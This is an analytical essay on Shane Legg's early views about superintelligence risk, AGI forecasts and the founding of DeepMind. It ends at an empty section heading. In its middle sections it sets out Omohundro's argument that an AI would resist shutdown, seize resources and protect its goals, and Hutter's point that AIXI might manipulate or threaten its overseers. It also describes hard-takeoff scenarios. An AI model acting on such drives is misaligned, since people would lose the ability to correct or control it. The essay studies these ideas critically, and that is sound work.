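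Improvement could also slow down. If each gain in a machine's ability lets it make a further gain half as large, all the later gains together only equal the first, but if each gain is a little larger than the one before, the total grows without limit. Nobody in 2008 had measured which case applied. Yudkowsky and the economist Robin Hanson argued about this at length, and Yudkowsky's institute published the exchange as *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (2013). Yudkowsky believed in the explosion, but *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (2013), his paper on the subject, still listed the "returns on cognitive reinvestment" among the open questions.

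Legg's warning does not depend on an intelligence explosion. Even if machines took fifty years to get from human level to far beyond it, people would end up living with something more intelligent than themselves. But they could learn from fifty years of experience with weaker machines, so preparing beforehand would matter less.

### "Power amplifies intention"

Legg argues that humans dominate life on earth because of their intelligence, since many animals are larger, stronger or faster. A machine that surpassed human intelligence would therefore be a source of enormous power. In a draft of his chapter on AI risk, Yudkowsky (2006) points out that guns are themselves a product of intelligence. This answers the objection that a lone genius has little power without money, weapons or followers. People invented money as well as weapons, and a more intelligent machine might invent things of its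 own.

Legg quotes Lord Acton's 1887 remark that power tends to corrupt, but thinks it may be too pessimistic about human nature. In his view, power "amplifies intention" and is neither good nor evil in itself. A super intelligent machine would have nearly absolute power because, by definition, it could achieve a vast range of goals. Such a machine could bring "some kind of a nightmare scenario" or an age of unprecedented prosperity.

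Legg does not explain whose intention he means. If he means the builders', the danger is that bad or careless people will control the machine. His earlier remark that people should define a machine's primary objective fits this reading. But a machine might also fail to carry out what its builders intended, and its power would then amplify the mistake, however good their intentions were. Lord Acton's remark does not help here, because it concerns what power does to human character.

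### The case for preparing early

Legg thinks the matter is urgent because people have tended to work out the social and ethical side of a technology only after it caused problems. Even gender and racial equality took centuries of debate, he writes, and many parts of the world still do not accept them. If people wait until intelligent machines seem very likely to appear soon, he warns, "it will be too late to thoroughly discuss and contemplate the issues involved".

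The example of equality also suggests that a few decades' head start may not achieve much, if centuries of debate were not enough to settle a moral question. Part of the trouble was that some people benefited from inequality, and more time to think would not have removed their interest in keeping it.

It is also hard to make a machine safe before anybody knows how it will work. An engineer in 1850 could have worried about air crashes, but could hardly have designed a black box recorder. The thesis contains a partial answer. Legg says theoretical tools are starting to emerge for studying highly intelligent machines that do not yet exist, and he hopes more people will use AIXI in this way. How much this can help depends on how closely real machines resemble AIXI.

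Legg's conclusion is that if there is even a small probability of such machines in the foreseeable future, it is "only prudent" to prepare. The reasoning is the same as for insurance. Preparing is worthwhile if

p × r × L > C

where p is the probability that the machines arrive, r is how far preparation would then reduce the chance of disaster, L is the loss in a disaster, and C is the cost of preparing. Suppose that p is 1%, that preparation lowers the risk by one percentage point, and that seven billion lives are at stake. Preparing then saves 700,000 lives on average. A few dozen researchers would be cheap at that price.

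Legg argues at length that p is not negligible, and more briefly that L is immense. He says almost nothing about r. If early work is useless, r is zero and the size of the disaster makes no difference. r could even be negative, since one of his aims was to promote super intelligent machines as a subject for scientific study, and that attention might bring the machines sooner.

The argument also has a gap concerning p, because being unable to rule something out does not make it likely enough to act on. Solomonoff's prior, for example, gives every computable possibility a probability above zero, but most of these are far too small to matter. With a tiny p and a huge L, the same argument would justify preparing for almost any imaginable disaster. Legg's defence is that he had described specific routes, with working research groups and figures for computing power. This makes p larger than it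 would be for a bare possibility, although he could not say how large. Yudkowsky faced the same difficulty. He wrote that there are no accident statistics for AI catastrophes as there are for asteroid strikes, and he thought this made them "more worrisome, not less".

The argument is strongest as a case for modest measures, and that is all Legg asks for. He does not propose slowing or regulating AI research. He asks in the title of his last section whether building intelligent machines is a good idea, but never quite answers. He advises people to prepare, and says that if they do, they might avoid disaster and gain a great deal.

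### Whom Legg credits

Legg refers his readers to others for the safety work itself. Besides the Singularity Institute, he names three well-known people who had spoken or written about the dangers of advanced AI: Bill Joy, a co-founder of the computer company Sun Microsystems; Nick Bostrom, the philosopher who directed the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford; and Sir Martin Rees, the Cambridge astronomer who was then president of the Royal Society. He does not describe their arguments, which leaves out a disagreement, because Joy had proposed in 2000 that people give up some lines of research altogether.

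Legg mentions that Yudkowsky had written about safety, ethics and how to develop friendly AI, but he doesn't describe any of Yudkowsky's ideas. One of these writings, *Creating Friendly AI 1.0*, sets out design features that Yudkowsky thought a benevolent machine would need. The thesis's 14-page bibliography lists nothing by Yudkowsky, Bostrom, Joy, Rees or Hay, and its only source for the intelligence explosion is Good's paper.

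Legg also stops quoting Good just before a condition about control. Good's sentence about the last invention that people need ever make goes on to require that the machine be "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control". Writers often leave this condition out, and Legg may have copied a shortened version. But the condition was the closest thing in his source to a statement of the safety problem.

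### How a machine might come to do harm

Legg does not explain how a machine would come to act against people. He refers to the nightmares of science fiction, but remarks that writers cast machines as villains because it suits the plot. He also does not set out a research programme, with problems to solve and ways to tell whether they have been solved. Two papers that appeared in print in 2008 go further on both points.

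One is by the American computer scientist Steve Omohundro. In *The Basic AI Drives* (2007), which he put online in November 2007 and published in the proceedings of the Memphis AGI conference, he argues that a machine with a harmless goal can still be dangerous. His example, in the *AGI-08 Talk* (2009) that he gave at the conference in March 2008, is a robot that wants only to play chess:

- If someone turns the robot off, it will win no more games, so it has a reason to prevent that. Suppose it expects to win 1,000 more games if it keeps running. Raising its chance of staying on from 90% to 99% is then worth 90 wins to it.
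- More computing power, energy and matter would help it play better. Unless its goal includes some concern for other people, it has no reason to mind taking these from them.
- Better algorithms would improve all its future games, so it has a reason to rewrite itself. If its designers try to prevent this, it will treat their barriers as one more problem to solve.
- If someone changed its goal, its future self would stop pursuing chess, so it has a reason to protect the goal it has.

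Omohundro calls these tendencies "drives", by which he means that they will be present unless designers deliberately counteract them. He explains them without assuming malice or human emotion. The chess robot protects its queen and resists being switched off because both help it win.

The argument applies to a machine that makes long-term plans about the world. An ordinary chess program looks for the best move in the present position, and whether anyone switches it on tomorrow has no bearing on its choice. Omohundro argues that powerful systems will move towards consistent long-term goals because inconsistency is wasteful. A person who prefers Memphis to New York, New York to Chicago and Chicago to Memphis could travel in circles forever and waste money on every trip. A machine that can rewrite itself would have reason to remove such weaknesses. Still, a machine with perfectly consistent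 preferences might have preferences only about its next move. Omohundro shows what a certain kind of agent would do, but is less convincing in arguing that every powerful AI will be of that kind.

In a later post on his website, *The Basic AI Drives in One Sentence* (2016), he allowed exceptions for "perverse" goals, such as wanting to turn oneself off, but considered them irrelevant to most real systems. In *Formalizing Convergent Instrumental Goals*, Tsvi Benson-Tilsen and Nate Soares found his arguments compelling but "primarily philosophical", and set out to put them into mathematics. Others were less impressed. A research group at Utrecht University titled a 2018 blog post *The fantasies around “basic AI drives”*.

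The other paper is Yudkowsky's *Artificial Intelligence as a Positive and Negative Factor in Global Risk* (2008), a chapter in a book that Bostrom co-edited. Yudkowsky warns against assuming that a machine will do something because it could, which he calls the Giant Cheesecake Fallacy. A superintelligence could bake a cheesecake the size of a city, but that is no reason to expect giant cheesecakes unless it wants to bake them. Legg avoids the fallacy by leaving open whether the machine will do good or harm, but he doesn't explain what would determine which it does.

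Yudkowsky describes two ways in which well-meaning builders could fail. In a philosophical failure, they give the machine the wrong goal, so it would help nobody even if it worked as intended. In a technical failure, the machine does not work the way they believe it does. His example of a technical failure is a 2001 proposal by the computer scientist Bill Hibbard to build machines that learn to recognise human happiness and then value it. The recogniser might respond to a tiny picture of a smile as strongly as to a happy person. The machine would seem to work while it was weak and could only please people by helping them, but once it was powerful enough, it might fill the galaxy with tiny smiling faces.

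In *Reply to AIRisk*, Hibbard (2006) objected that Yudkowsky had confused reinforcement learning with one particular algorithm. He wrote that reinforcement learning merely separates a machine's motives from the means it uses to achieve them. That is a fair point about the framework, but the builders must still specify the right motives. The dispute bore directly on Legg's subject because AIXI is a reinforcement learning agent. Yudkowsky sent a copy of his answer to an AGI mailing list in June 2006, two years before Legg submitted the thesis.

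Yudkowsky defined the task as choosing a powerful system whose good effects one can justifiably predict. He pointed to the way engineers check computer chips, in which a person guides a program through a very long mathematical proof and a simpler program verifies every step. Perhaps an AI could check changes to its own code in a similar way, so that its goals stayed the same. He did not work this out in detail, and proving that the goals stay the same helps only if they were right to begin with. But a researcher could start working on this idea, whereas Legg's chapter only encourages people to explore the subject.

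A later paper by the philosopher Michael Prinzing shows how little Legg would have had to add. Prinzing begins almost as Legg does, saying that there is a non-trivial chance of superintelligence, that it could do great good or great harm, and that people need to act long before it arrives. He then says this is difficult because most goals that people could give a machine allow "perverse instantiations", ways of satisfying the goal that those people never wanted.

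### What the mathematics contributes

Very little of the warning comes from the formal chapters. The figures for the brain and for computers come from neuroscience textbooks, newspapers and technology magazines. The intelligence explosion is Good's idea, and the point about ethics lagging behind technology is an observation about history. Legg uses his fifth chapter to suggest where to look for ways to scale down AIXI, and his fourth to propose a test for evolving agents, but both uses concern building the machines. When he discusses the danger, he draws only on his informal definition of intelligence, so a reader could skip every theorem and still follow and assess the warning.

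The theory could have supplied some of what is missing. Stuart Armstrong, a researcher at Bostrom's institute, later used AIXI in *General Purpose Intelligence* to argue that an extremely intelligent agent could have almost any goal. If he is right, people cannot count on machines becoming benevolent as they become more intelligent.

The theory also suggests that AIXI could be dangerous if people hand out its reward, because it could get more by influencing them. Hutter wrote in his 2005 book on universal AI, which Legg cites throughout the thesis, that sufficiently intelligent agents might increase their rewards by psychologically manipulating or threatening their human teachers. Legg's chapter on the dangers does not mention this possibility.

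## Legg's blog and talks on when AGI would come and whether it could be made safe

In his thesis, Legg urges people to prepare for superintelligence but does not say how long they have or exactly what to do. He addressed both questions on his blog, in talks and in an interview between 2006 and 2011. His expected date for AGI barely changed in those years, but his thinking about safety did. In 2006 he tried to show that nobody could prove a powerful AI safe. By 2009 he had a plan to fund several AGI projects and make the most promising one as safe as possible.

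### The forecast of December 2009

Legg reviewed his predictions at the end of each year. In *Tick, tock, tick, tock… BING* (2009), he wrote that for ten years he had predicted roughly human-level AGI in 2025. This time he also tried to quantify his uncertainty. The most likely year was still about 2025, but the mean was 2028 because he gave some probability to the 2030s. He was 90% confident that AGI would arrive between 2018 and 2036.

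If he had held this view for ten years, he formed it around 1999, well before he joined IDSIA. In 2023 he told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that he had formed it around 2001, after reading Kurzweil's *The Age of Spiritual Machines*. By either account, he already expected AGI within a few decades when he started working with Hutter. The reasons he gave in 2009 also concern computers, the brain and neural networks, not universal AI.

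Legg began with a graph he had made of the speed of the fastest computers over 50 years, measured by LINPACK, a standard test in which a computer solves a large system of equations. He predicted that the fastest machines would reach about 10^18 operations per second by 2020 and 10^20 before 2030. A desktop PC with two good graphics cards could already do about 10^13. He concluded that computing power was probably no longer the obstacle. The main question was whether anyone could find the right algorithms, and faster computers would help find them by making the search easier and letting less efficient algorithms succeed.

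His second reason came from the neuroscience he was learning at the Gatsby Unit. The brain appears to use temporal-difference learning, the method Legg had worked on for his thesis. It also appears to switch between repeating actions that were rewarded before and using a model of the world to predict an action's consequences. Legg treated each such finding as a hint for AGI designers. As the hints accumulate, he argued, the space in which a working design is known to exist "contracts exponentially". If each hint rules out half of the possible designs, ten independent hints leave about one in a thousand. But the remaining space could still be enormous, and Legg had no way to estimate how long it would take to search.

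The cortex was the hard part, and Legg suspected that neuroscientists studying it would be of little use to AGI for at least five years. He guessed that machine learning would provide a substitute within ten years. His first candidate was the deep belief network, a neural network with many layers, trained one layer at a time. Researchers largely dropped that method within a few years, but he was right that many-layered networks would become powerful, which was a much more specific bet than any in his thesis.

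### Shulman's objection

Carl Shulman, an AI risk researcher who worked with the Singularity Institute, objected in the comments that Legg was too confident. He argued that other people were just as clever and knew as much about AI and neuroscience, but their predictions did not cluster in the same years. Shulman thought Legg needed a good explanation of why they disagreed with him before he could be 90% sure of an 18-year window.

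Legg replied that he knew very few people who followed theoretical neuroscience, cared about AGI and also thought about the growth of computing power. Those he had asked gave roughly similar estimates, though he admitted that this was quite likely a selection effect. Shulman then named Josh Tenenbaum, an MIT cognitive scientist with strong expertise in both fields, who disagreed very strongly, especially with the 90% figure. "Let's hope that he's right," Legg answered. He added that cognitive science was unlikely to help much with AGI, but conceded that he had not had much exposure to it.

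Shulman made the stronger case in this exchange. Legg had chosen people who shared the interests that led him to his own forecast, so their agreement was weak evidence for it. He also dismissed an expert from a field he barely knew. But when he heard that AGI might be further away, his first response was to hope so, which suggests that he did not regard an early date as good news.

### The shape of the curve

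On 31 December 2011 Legg left his forecast unchanged and described it as a log-normal distribution with a mode of 2025 and a mean of 2028, provided that nothing like a nuclear war happened. A quantity is log-normal if its logarithm follows a bell curve. The probability starts at zero, rises to a peak and then falls slowly, which suits an event that must lie in the future but might take a very long time to happen.

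These two figures are enough to reconstruct the curve, once one assumes a starting date. If the clock starts at the beginning of 2010, the mode is 15 years away and the mean 18:

e^(μ − σ²) = 15

e^(μ + σ²/2) = 18

Dividing the second equation by the first gives e^(3σ²/2) = 1.2, so σ is about 0.35 and μ about 2.83. The median is e^μ, or about 17 years, so the curve gives a 50% chance of AGI by the end of 2026. The table compares the curve with the ranges Legg published.

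| | Start | End |
|---|---|---|
| Legg's 90% range, 2009 | 2018 | 2036 |
| Fitted curve, leaving out 5% at each end | mid-2019 | early 2040 |
| Fitted curve, shortest range containing 90% | early 2018 | mid-2037 |
| Legg's 80% range, 2011 interview | 2018 | 2050 |

Legg's 90% range from 2009 is very close to the shortest range that contains 90% of the probability. The usual method, which leaves out 5% at each end, gives a range that ends about four years later. His mode, mean and range therefore fit together well, and he had probably worked from an actual curve. On that curve, 2025 is the most likely year but has a probability of only about 7%, so the fact that it has passed is only weak evidence against the forecast.

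In an email interview earlier in 2011, Legg had given a 10% chance of human-level AI by 2018, 50% by 2028 and 90% by 2050, assuming no wars or disasters. These figures do not match the forecast on his blog, because they make 2028 the median rather than the mean. They are also almost exactly log-normal if time is again measured from 2010, but the curve is nearly twice as wide, with a mode of about 2022 and a mean of about 2032. The difference may only mean that he answered the email quickly. Both forecasts centred on 2028, but they differed in width, which was what Shulman had objected to.

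### How the predictions turned out

Legg narrowly missed with his prediction that a supercomputer would reach 10^18 floating-point operations per second by 2020. The fastest machine in November 2009 scored 1.76 × 10^15 on the LINPACK benchmark, so the prediction required growth of about 570 times. Japan's Fugaku led the November 2020 list with 4.4 × 10^17, about 250 times the 2009 score. Frontier, in Tennessee, passed 10^18 in May 2022, about a year and a half late.

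Legg expected computing power to reach 10^20 operations per second before 2030, and for the purpose he cared about, it grew faster than that. In 2024 Elon Musk's company xAI opened a data centre with 100,000 Nvidia H100 chips, each of which can do at most about 10^15 low-precision operations per second, or 10^20 in total. Neural networks can use this arithmetic, which is much less precise than LINPACK requires. By the same LINPACK test as before, his figure looks much too high, because the fastest machine on the list at the end of 2025 was below 2 × 10^18.

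In 2011 he also predicted that an impressive "proto-AGI" would appear within eight years. He meant one system with basic vision, hearing, movement and language, nearly all of it learned, that could solve a range of simple problems, including new ones. By the end of 2019 researchers had built systems that learned each of these abilities, but nobody had combined them all in one system. DeepMind came close in 2022 with Gato, a single network that could play video games, describe pictures, hold a simple conversation and stack blocks with a robot arm. Gato did not process sound, and it usually needed further training to do well on a new task. The prediction therefore missed its date, although a determined team could perhaps have built something of the kind by 2019.

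It is too early to judge Legg's main forecast. On 25 November 2026 he put the chance of "Minimal AGI" before 2028 at over 50%, with a provisional estimate of 65%, as Digg reported in *Shane Legg gives 'Minimal AGI' before 2028 a 65% shot*. He defines minimal AGI as an artificial agent that can do the kinds of cognitive tasks that people can typically do. Full AGI, in his terms, would also match the achievements of the most exceptional people, such as developing a new theory in physics.

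Legg's new estimate of a 65% chance of AGI before 2028 is close to the 57% from his 2010 curve, but nearly 17 of the 18 years have passed. Someone who still believed the old curve, and knew only that AGI had not arrived by late November 2026, would now give it about a 14% chance of arriving before 2028. Legg's estimate is more than four times as high, so he must have become more confident because of what he has seen since 2010.

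Part of the difference could also come from the definition. In 2009 he wrote only of "roughly human level AGI", and he predicted that sceptics would deny it had arrived when it did. He may well be right, but that makes the forecast hard to score. Doing what a typical person can do is a lower standard than doing everything any person can do, and the 2009 wording could cover either.

### Could anyone prove an AI friendly?

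The Singularity Institute wanted a design that its builders could prove safe before they ran it. In two blog posts in 2006, Legg argued that no such proof was possible for a powerful AI. Later readers understood his argument to depend on Gödel's incompleteness theorem, as does the limit on proofs about predictors in the fifth chapter of his thesis. Proving that a machine is both powerful and safe requires proving that it is powerful, and the argument was that this can't be done beyond some level of power. Legg had only a sketch of a proof, and it turned out to be flawed.

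One weakness is that a safety proof need not include a proof of power. A programmer can prove that a chess program never makes an illegal move without knowing whether it plays well. Similarly, somebody might prove that a design is safe if it turns out to be powerful, and then find out by experiment whether it is powerful.

A second weakness of many arguments of this kind is that they are about all possible programs, while designers can choose one that they are able to prove things about. For example, no general method can tell whether any given program will eventually stop, but it is easy to prove that a program that counts to ten will stop.

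Yudkowsky made the same point in general terms in a reply to people who call friendly AI impossible. *On Controllability of AI* (Yampolskiy, 2020) quotes the reply at length. Yudkowsky argued that calling the problem impossible is a claim about every design anyone will ever think of, so a single counterexample would refute it. He compared it with saying that nobody can build a heavier-than-air flying machine. He allowed that the problem might be beyond human ability, but thought it more likely that people could solve it and would not get round to it in time.

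This answers the claim of impossibility but gives no reason to think that a proof is within reach. Yampolskiy agrees that people should study the problem before giving up on it, but argues that they cannot fully control a superintelligence. His standard is very high, since he considers anything less than complete safety insufficient when human survival is at stake.

Legg's posts also dealt with the difficulty of formally defining "friendly", an objection that still holds even though his sketch failed. A proof needs an exact statement of what it is meant to prove, and moral philosophers have not agreed on one. Goertzel also pointed out, in an essay published by IEET, an institute for the ethics of technology, that a proof only covers what its assumptions cover. If a machine valued cheesecake at 0.001 on some scale and an arithmetic error in the hardware turned this into 10^50, a flawless proof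 about the design would not help unless it also covered the hardware.

Legg seems to have let the impossibility argument go. When he debated the subject with Yudkowsky two years later, he argued mainly about time.

### Safety first or AGI first

The debate took place in the comments on Yudkowsky's essay *The Magnitude of His Own Folly* (2008). Yudkowsky describes looking back in late 2002 at the AI designs he had proposed in 1997 and seeing that they would have led to disaster if anyone had built them. He had known he might be making a fundamental mistake, and had thought of good arguments for accepting that risk. He concluded that he should have refused to go ahead until he knew positively that it was safe.

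Legg summed up this position as solving friendliness first and building a powerful AGI only afterwards. He called it risky because people who work on safety without a concrete AGI design would probably miss important things, and because solving friendliness would take longer than building the first powerful AGI, so somebody else would build one first.

Yudkowsky replied that the two tasks cannot be separated. He described Friendly AI as AGI research that has already ruled out large parts of the space of possible designs as unstable, and said that "do the right thing" is not a module engineers can add. He thought that people who watch their competitors cannot see what solving the problem requires, and wrote that a project can be safer than the others and still kill everyone.

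Legg granted the first point but said that it made no difference. He thought the institute was unlikely to finish first or affect the future, because it was one small group among many and was working on a harder version of the problem with fewer of the available methods. Most AI researchers he talked to about AGI safety thought the idea was nuts, including some who expected superintelligent machines within a few decades. If one of them was going to switch on such a machine, he preferred one "that will only probably kill us" to one that almost certainly would. His position was to "maximise the safety of the first powerful AGI", since that was likely to be the one that mattered.

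The dispute is mainly about how much partial safety helps. As an invented example, suppose that reckless projects give humanity a 1% chance of survival. A careful project would give it a 90% chance but has only a 5% chance of finishing first, while a hurried project that does some safety work has a 40% chance of finishing first.

- Backing the careful project gives a survival chance of 0.05 × 0.9 + 0.95 × 0.01, or about 5.5%.
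- If the hurried project's machine is 20% likely to be safe, backing it gives 0.4 × 0.2 + 0.6 × 0.01, or about 8.6%.
- If the hurried machine is only 5% likely to be safe, the figure falls to 2.6%.

The two strategies are equally good if a machine built in a hurry has about a 12% chance of being safe. Legg assumed that ordinary care could achieve roughly those odds. Yudkowsky thought that nearly every design short of a full solution would fail completely, and he reported that AGI researchers wanted to go ahead without understanding even the basic problems he had already worked out.

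Another commenter, Vladimir, asked Legg how he could know that a hurried plan had any chance of success. Vladimir argued that if Legg did know the plan had a 1% chance, it would already count as a rough design for friendly AI, and using it would make sense when disaster was otherwise 99.9% likely. But Legg might just be thinking wishfully. Legg had no figures to answer with, though Yudkowsky could not show that partial safety was worthless either.

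Goertzel, who joined the discussion, was glad that people were doing both theoretical and practical work. He suggested that if somebody made a breakthrough by experiment, people who had already thought hard about friendly AI could guide the next steps. Legg made a similar proposal the following year.

### "Funding safe AGI"

Legg criticised the Singularity Institute but was on good terms with it. After his doctorate he won a $10,000 prize from its Canadian branch. In an August 2009 blog post, "Funding safe AGI", he suggested what such an organisation should do.

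He had the impression that the institute considered AGI so dangerous that only one centrally coordinated effort, aimed at a provably correct system, had any hope of producing something safe. He compared this to betting on one horse, "and a highly constrained horse at that", which he thought almost certain to fail. His alternative was a parent organisation that would work like a venture capital firm:

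1. The parent funds several promising AGI teams with different ideas.
2. It drops teams that make no progress and takes on new ones.
3. Meanwhile, it develops general ideas about AGI safety in the background.
4. When one team starts to make serious progress, the parent concentrates on making that team's design as safe as possible.

The first two steps make success more likely. If each of five teams had an independent 10% chance of building AGI, there would be a 41% chance that at least one succeeded. The last two steps deal with Legg's complaint that safety researchers had no concrete design to study. The researchers would prepare while waiting for one.

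The plan depends on how much time passes between serious progress and danger. Suppose that making a known design safe takes two years, that background research has already saved six months, and that the parent needs three months to recognise that a team has made serious progress. If the design takes five years to become dangerous, the safety researchers have plenty of time. If it takes six months, they have three months to do 18 months of work.

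The parent would then have to stop its own team for more than a year and hope that no outside team caught up. Legg wrote of making the design safer at this stage but did not mention stopping work on it. A parent that had funded several fast teams might also have trained its own competitors, if people left a team it had halted. And if Yudkowsky was right that safety has to be part of the design from the start, even five years might go into improving the wrong design.

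Believers in sudden progress therefore had good reason to reject the plan. Goertzel (2010), in *The Singularity Institute's Scary Idea (and Why I Don't Buy It)*, could not find a clear statement of the institute's argument, so he put one together himself. As he reconstructed it, an advanced AGI built without a provably friendly design will probably improve very rapidly, in a "hard takeoff", and then probably end up as one of the vast majority of possible minds that would not keep humans around. Goertzel thought the argument made sense given its premises, but he did not accept them.

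A later critique, *Evaluating the feasibility of SI's plan* (2013), also identified a hard takeoff as a possible reason for insisting on mathematical design. It added that the institute's proof might be wrong, and that a working AGI would have to depart a long way from the ideal mathematics it came from. Sudden progress would be bad for both strategies, because Legg's safety team would run out of time and the institute would have to get its proof right at the first attempt, before anyone else built an AGI.

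### The Halloween scenario

About two months later, Legg described a case of sudden progress. On 31 October 2009 he gave a talk called "Machine Super Intelligence" at Birkbeck College in London, to about 50 people at a meeting of UKH+, a British group interested in using technology to go beyond human limits. The organiser, posting as estropico (2009), said the talk would cover Solomonoff induction, AIXI and the brain, and end with the question of whether building a super intelligent machine was a good idea.

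Legg answered that question with his final slide, the "Halloween Scenario", which Wood (2009), in *Halloween nightmare scenario, early 2020’s*, reported two days later. It made three assumptions about the early 2020s:

- Desktop computers that can do 10^15 operations per second, or a petaflop, will be widely available.
- AI researchers will have powerful algorithms of the deep belief network kind.
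- Scientists will understand reinforcement learning in the brain fairly well.

Legg concluded that many research groups would be working on brain-like AGI designs, and that some would get promising results and be given time on supercomputers a thousand times faster than the desktops of the day. The problem, he thought, was that there would still be no practical theory of friendly AI.

The danger is that a group could develop an almost human-level program on a desktop, where it seems harmless, and then move it to a supercomputer a thousand times faster. If the program could fully use the extra speed, it would do nearly three years of its former work every day. Wood wrote that superintelligence might then appear suddenly, with unpredictable results. Legg's funding plan would offer little protection, because the safety team could have only days between the promising result and the dangerous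 machine.

Wood considered two responses. One was to try to move researchers from other AGI work to friendly AI, which would be very hard because groups in many countries work independently. The other was to look for reasons to think AGI would take longer, which he considered reckless given the progress he had just heard about. One reader commented that people could probably create friendly AI only after they understood AGI, by which time it might be too late. This problem is the weak point of Legg's position, and he did not solve it in these years.

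Parts of the scenario have since come true. Many groups worked on AGI in the early 2020s, although the most successful designs were language models, which resemble the brain much less than Legg expected. A good desktop graphics card of 2022 could do roughly 8 × 10^13 operations per second, or 0.08 petaflops, at the precision Legg had used for his figures. It could reach a petaflop only in the best case, using much less precise arithmetic.

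The sudden jump from desktop to supercomputer did not happen. Companies already needed enormous computers to train their models, so once the models worked, they could not then increase their computing power a thousandfold. Abilities grew quickly, but over a series of ever larger models, so researchers could study weaker systems first. This was closer to the conditions Legg's funding plan required. But he was right about the missing theory. By the early 2020s, companies were training models on people's judgements of their answers, which improved the models' behaviour but did not guarantee that they would behave well.

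### The interview of 2011

When Legg answered the emailed questions in 2011, he was already running DeepMind with Hassabis and Suleyman. The interviewer sent the same questions to a number of experts to find out how seriously they took the risks of AI.

Legg's best-known answer was to a question about the probability of human extinction as a result of "badly done AI". He said that it depended a lot on definitions. He expected humans to die out eventually and thought technology would probably play a part, but he considered extinction within a year of something like human-level AI very different from extinction within a million years. For the one-year case he wrote, "I don't know. Maybe 5%, maybe 50%." He did not think anybody had a good estimate.

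Legg's figures of 5% and 50% for human extinction cover only the first year or so, and the question assumed that people had built the AI badly. He also offered them as examples of how little he knew, so they should not be read as a forecast of the overall chance that AI kills everyone. He thought prolonged suffering was quite unlikely, because a superintelligent machine that decided to get rid of people would do so "pretty efficiently", and he did not think anyone would deliberately design one to cause suffering.

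Legg called AI his "number 1 risk for this century". He ranked an engineered disease a close second, though he said he knew little about that risk.

Legg was more careful about the intelligence explosion than he had been in his thesis, and he distinguished what the builders would do from what the machine would do. He thought it more likely that the team that understood a human-level AGI would scale it up well beyond human level, and that the machine would probably start to improve itself after that. The next stage could be very fast or impossible, since even the best algorithms might gain less and less intelligence from extra computing power. If people do the first part of the scaling, they also have a chance to stop, which makes his funding plan somewhat more plausible.

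When asked whether researchers should work out how to make AI provably friendly before trying to build AGI, Legg called it "a bit of a chicken and egg issue". Researchers did not agree on what intelligence was or how a human-level AI would work, so it was hard to make one safe. He thought some theoretical questions were already worth studying, but expected abstract analysis to be "very shaky" without a concrete understanding of AGI. He had put the same view to Yudkowsky in 2008. One reader objected that understanding AGI is different from trying to build it, because researchers could study a range of designs and explore them only after checking that they were safe. Legg's answer does not rule this out, but it suggests that he expected to learn most of what he needed by building things.

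Legg also thought human-level AI would be getting close once a machine could learn to play a very wide range of games from raw sights and sounds, and use what it had learned in one game to play another.

When the interviewer asked how much more money the problem needed, Legg said "much more", but he doubted that money alone would help and thought it might even make things worse. He saw culture as the bigger obstacle, since serious study of the risks would remain fringe until people believed that human-level AI could arrive in their lifetimes. He thought awareness of the risks was too low, but he was also wary of it rising. By the time mainstream researchers started to worry, large companies or governments might begin to panic in secret, which could set off an arms race.

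## The decision to found a company with AGI as its mission

Legg gave this warning about a secret arms race while helping to run a company that was trying to build AGI. His blog, his talks and an investor's emails show what some of the people involved thought between 2009 and 2011. Most of the other evidence comes from what Hassabis and others told journalists years later. The fullest account is *The Infinity Machine* (2026), a biography of Hassabis by the journalist Sebastian Mallaby. According to the Council on Foreign Relations' *Sebastian Mallaby’s New CFR Book Details the Rise of DeepMind’s Demis Hassabis*, Mallaby talked with Hassabis for more than thirty hours, and much of the account therefore rests on Hassabis's memory.

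### The lecture of 2009

Mallaby writes that Hassabis and Legg bonded in 2009 at a lecture in which Legg warned of machines with agendas of their own. TBPN Digest (2026), summarising an interview with Mallaby, calls it "an AI safety lecture", though hardly anyone used that phrase at the time. A chapter-by-chapter summary of Mallaby's biography on tianpan.co (2026) says they met at the Gatsby Unit, where Legg worked. The unit is part of University College London, where Hassabis finished his doctorate in 2009.

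Legg may have mentioned this lecture in his December 2009 blog post, *Tick, tock, tick, tock… BING*. He says that he recently gave a talk at the Gatsby Unit on the singularity, the point at which machines would begin to improve faster than people can follow. The speaker, place and year match Mallaby's account, but Legg says only that he showed a graph of supercomputer speeds, and he mentions neither Hassabis nor a warning. He also gave the Halloween talk at Birkbeck that autumn, which did end with a nightmare scenario. The Gatsby talk is more likely to be the lecture Mallaby describes, because Hassabis had more reason to attend a talk at his own university than a meeting of futurists, but nothing from 2009 proves it.

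The date of Legg's lecture affects how much credit his warning deserves. Hassabis first met the investor Peter Thiel in August 2010, and Business Insider quotes Hassabis as saying, "I was preparing for that meeting for a year", which would mean he began in about August 2009. Legg called the lecture recent in late December, so it probably took place in the autumn. If so, Hassabis was already planning to raise money when he heard it, and he gained a partner from it rather than the idea of a company. But people often say "a year" loosely, and Hassabis and Legg may have known each other before the lecture.

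Hassabis was certainly interested in AI before he met Legg and, like Legg, had already reached his view of AGI's importance. Charles Matthews, who ran a Go tournament that Hassabis entered as a student at Cambridge, told Hodson that Hassabis "had a plan" and at 20 already thought certain things had to be in place before he could work on AI at the level he wanted.

### What each founder brought

Hassabis had already run one very ambitious technical company, and it had failed. He founded the games studio Elixir in 1998 to make a political simulation called *Republic: The Revolution*. According to tianpan.co, the design promised hundreds of towns and about a million citizens, each with beliefs and a daily routine. The game released in 2003 had one city. His engineers had learned not to tell him what they could not do, and he later admitted that "you can actually over-inspire people". He closed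 the studio in April 2005 and went to study the brain.

Demis Hassabis's doctoral research found that people with amnesia also have trouble imagining new experiences. This suggested that remembering the past and imagining the future depend on some of the same brain processes, which would be a useful hint for anyone designing an agent that plans. Hodson notes that Australian researchers questioned the finding in 2018.

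Legg contributed a precise definition of intelligence, a forecast of when AGI would arrive and several years of thinking about its dangers. He also knew people Hassabis did not. Millicosm's *Book Review*, a review of the biography, calls him Hassabis's link to a circle that included Kurzweil, Hutter and Yudkowsky.

Legg's thesis does not argue that a capable machine would resist being switched off, deceive its operators and accumulate resources, although it ends with that argument according to tianpan.co's summary of the biography. The points about switching off and resources are Omohundro's.

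Suleyman joined after Hassabis pitched the idea to him over a game of poker, according to tianpan.co. He had worked on human rights policy for Ken Livingstone, the Mayor of London, and had co-founded a consultancy whose clients included the United Nations and the World Bank. He knew how institutions work, and he cared about health, fairness and who governs a technology. His background gave the company a second source of concern about harm, independent of universal AI.

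Legg had wanted to see AGI built since before his doctorate. The same summary therefore oversimplifies his motives when it says that Hassabis wanted to solve intelligence, Legg wanted to solve it safely, and Suleyman wanted to put it to use.

### Why a company

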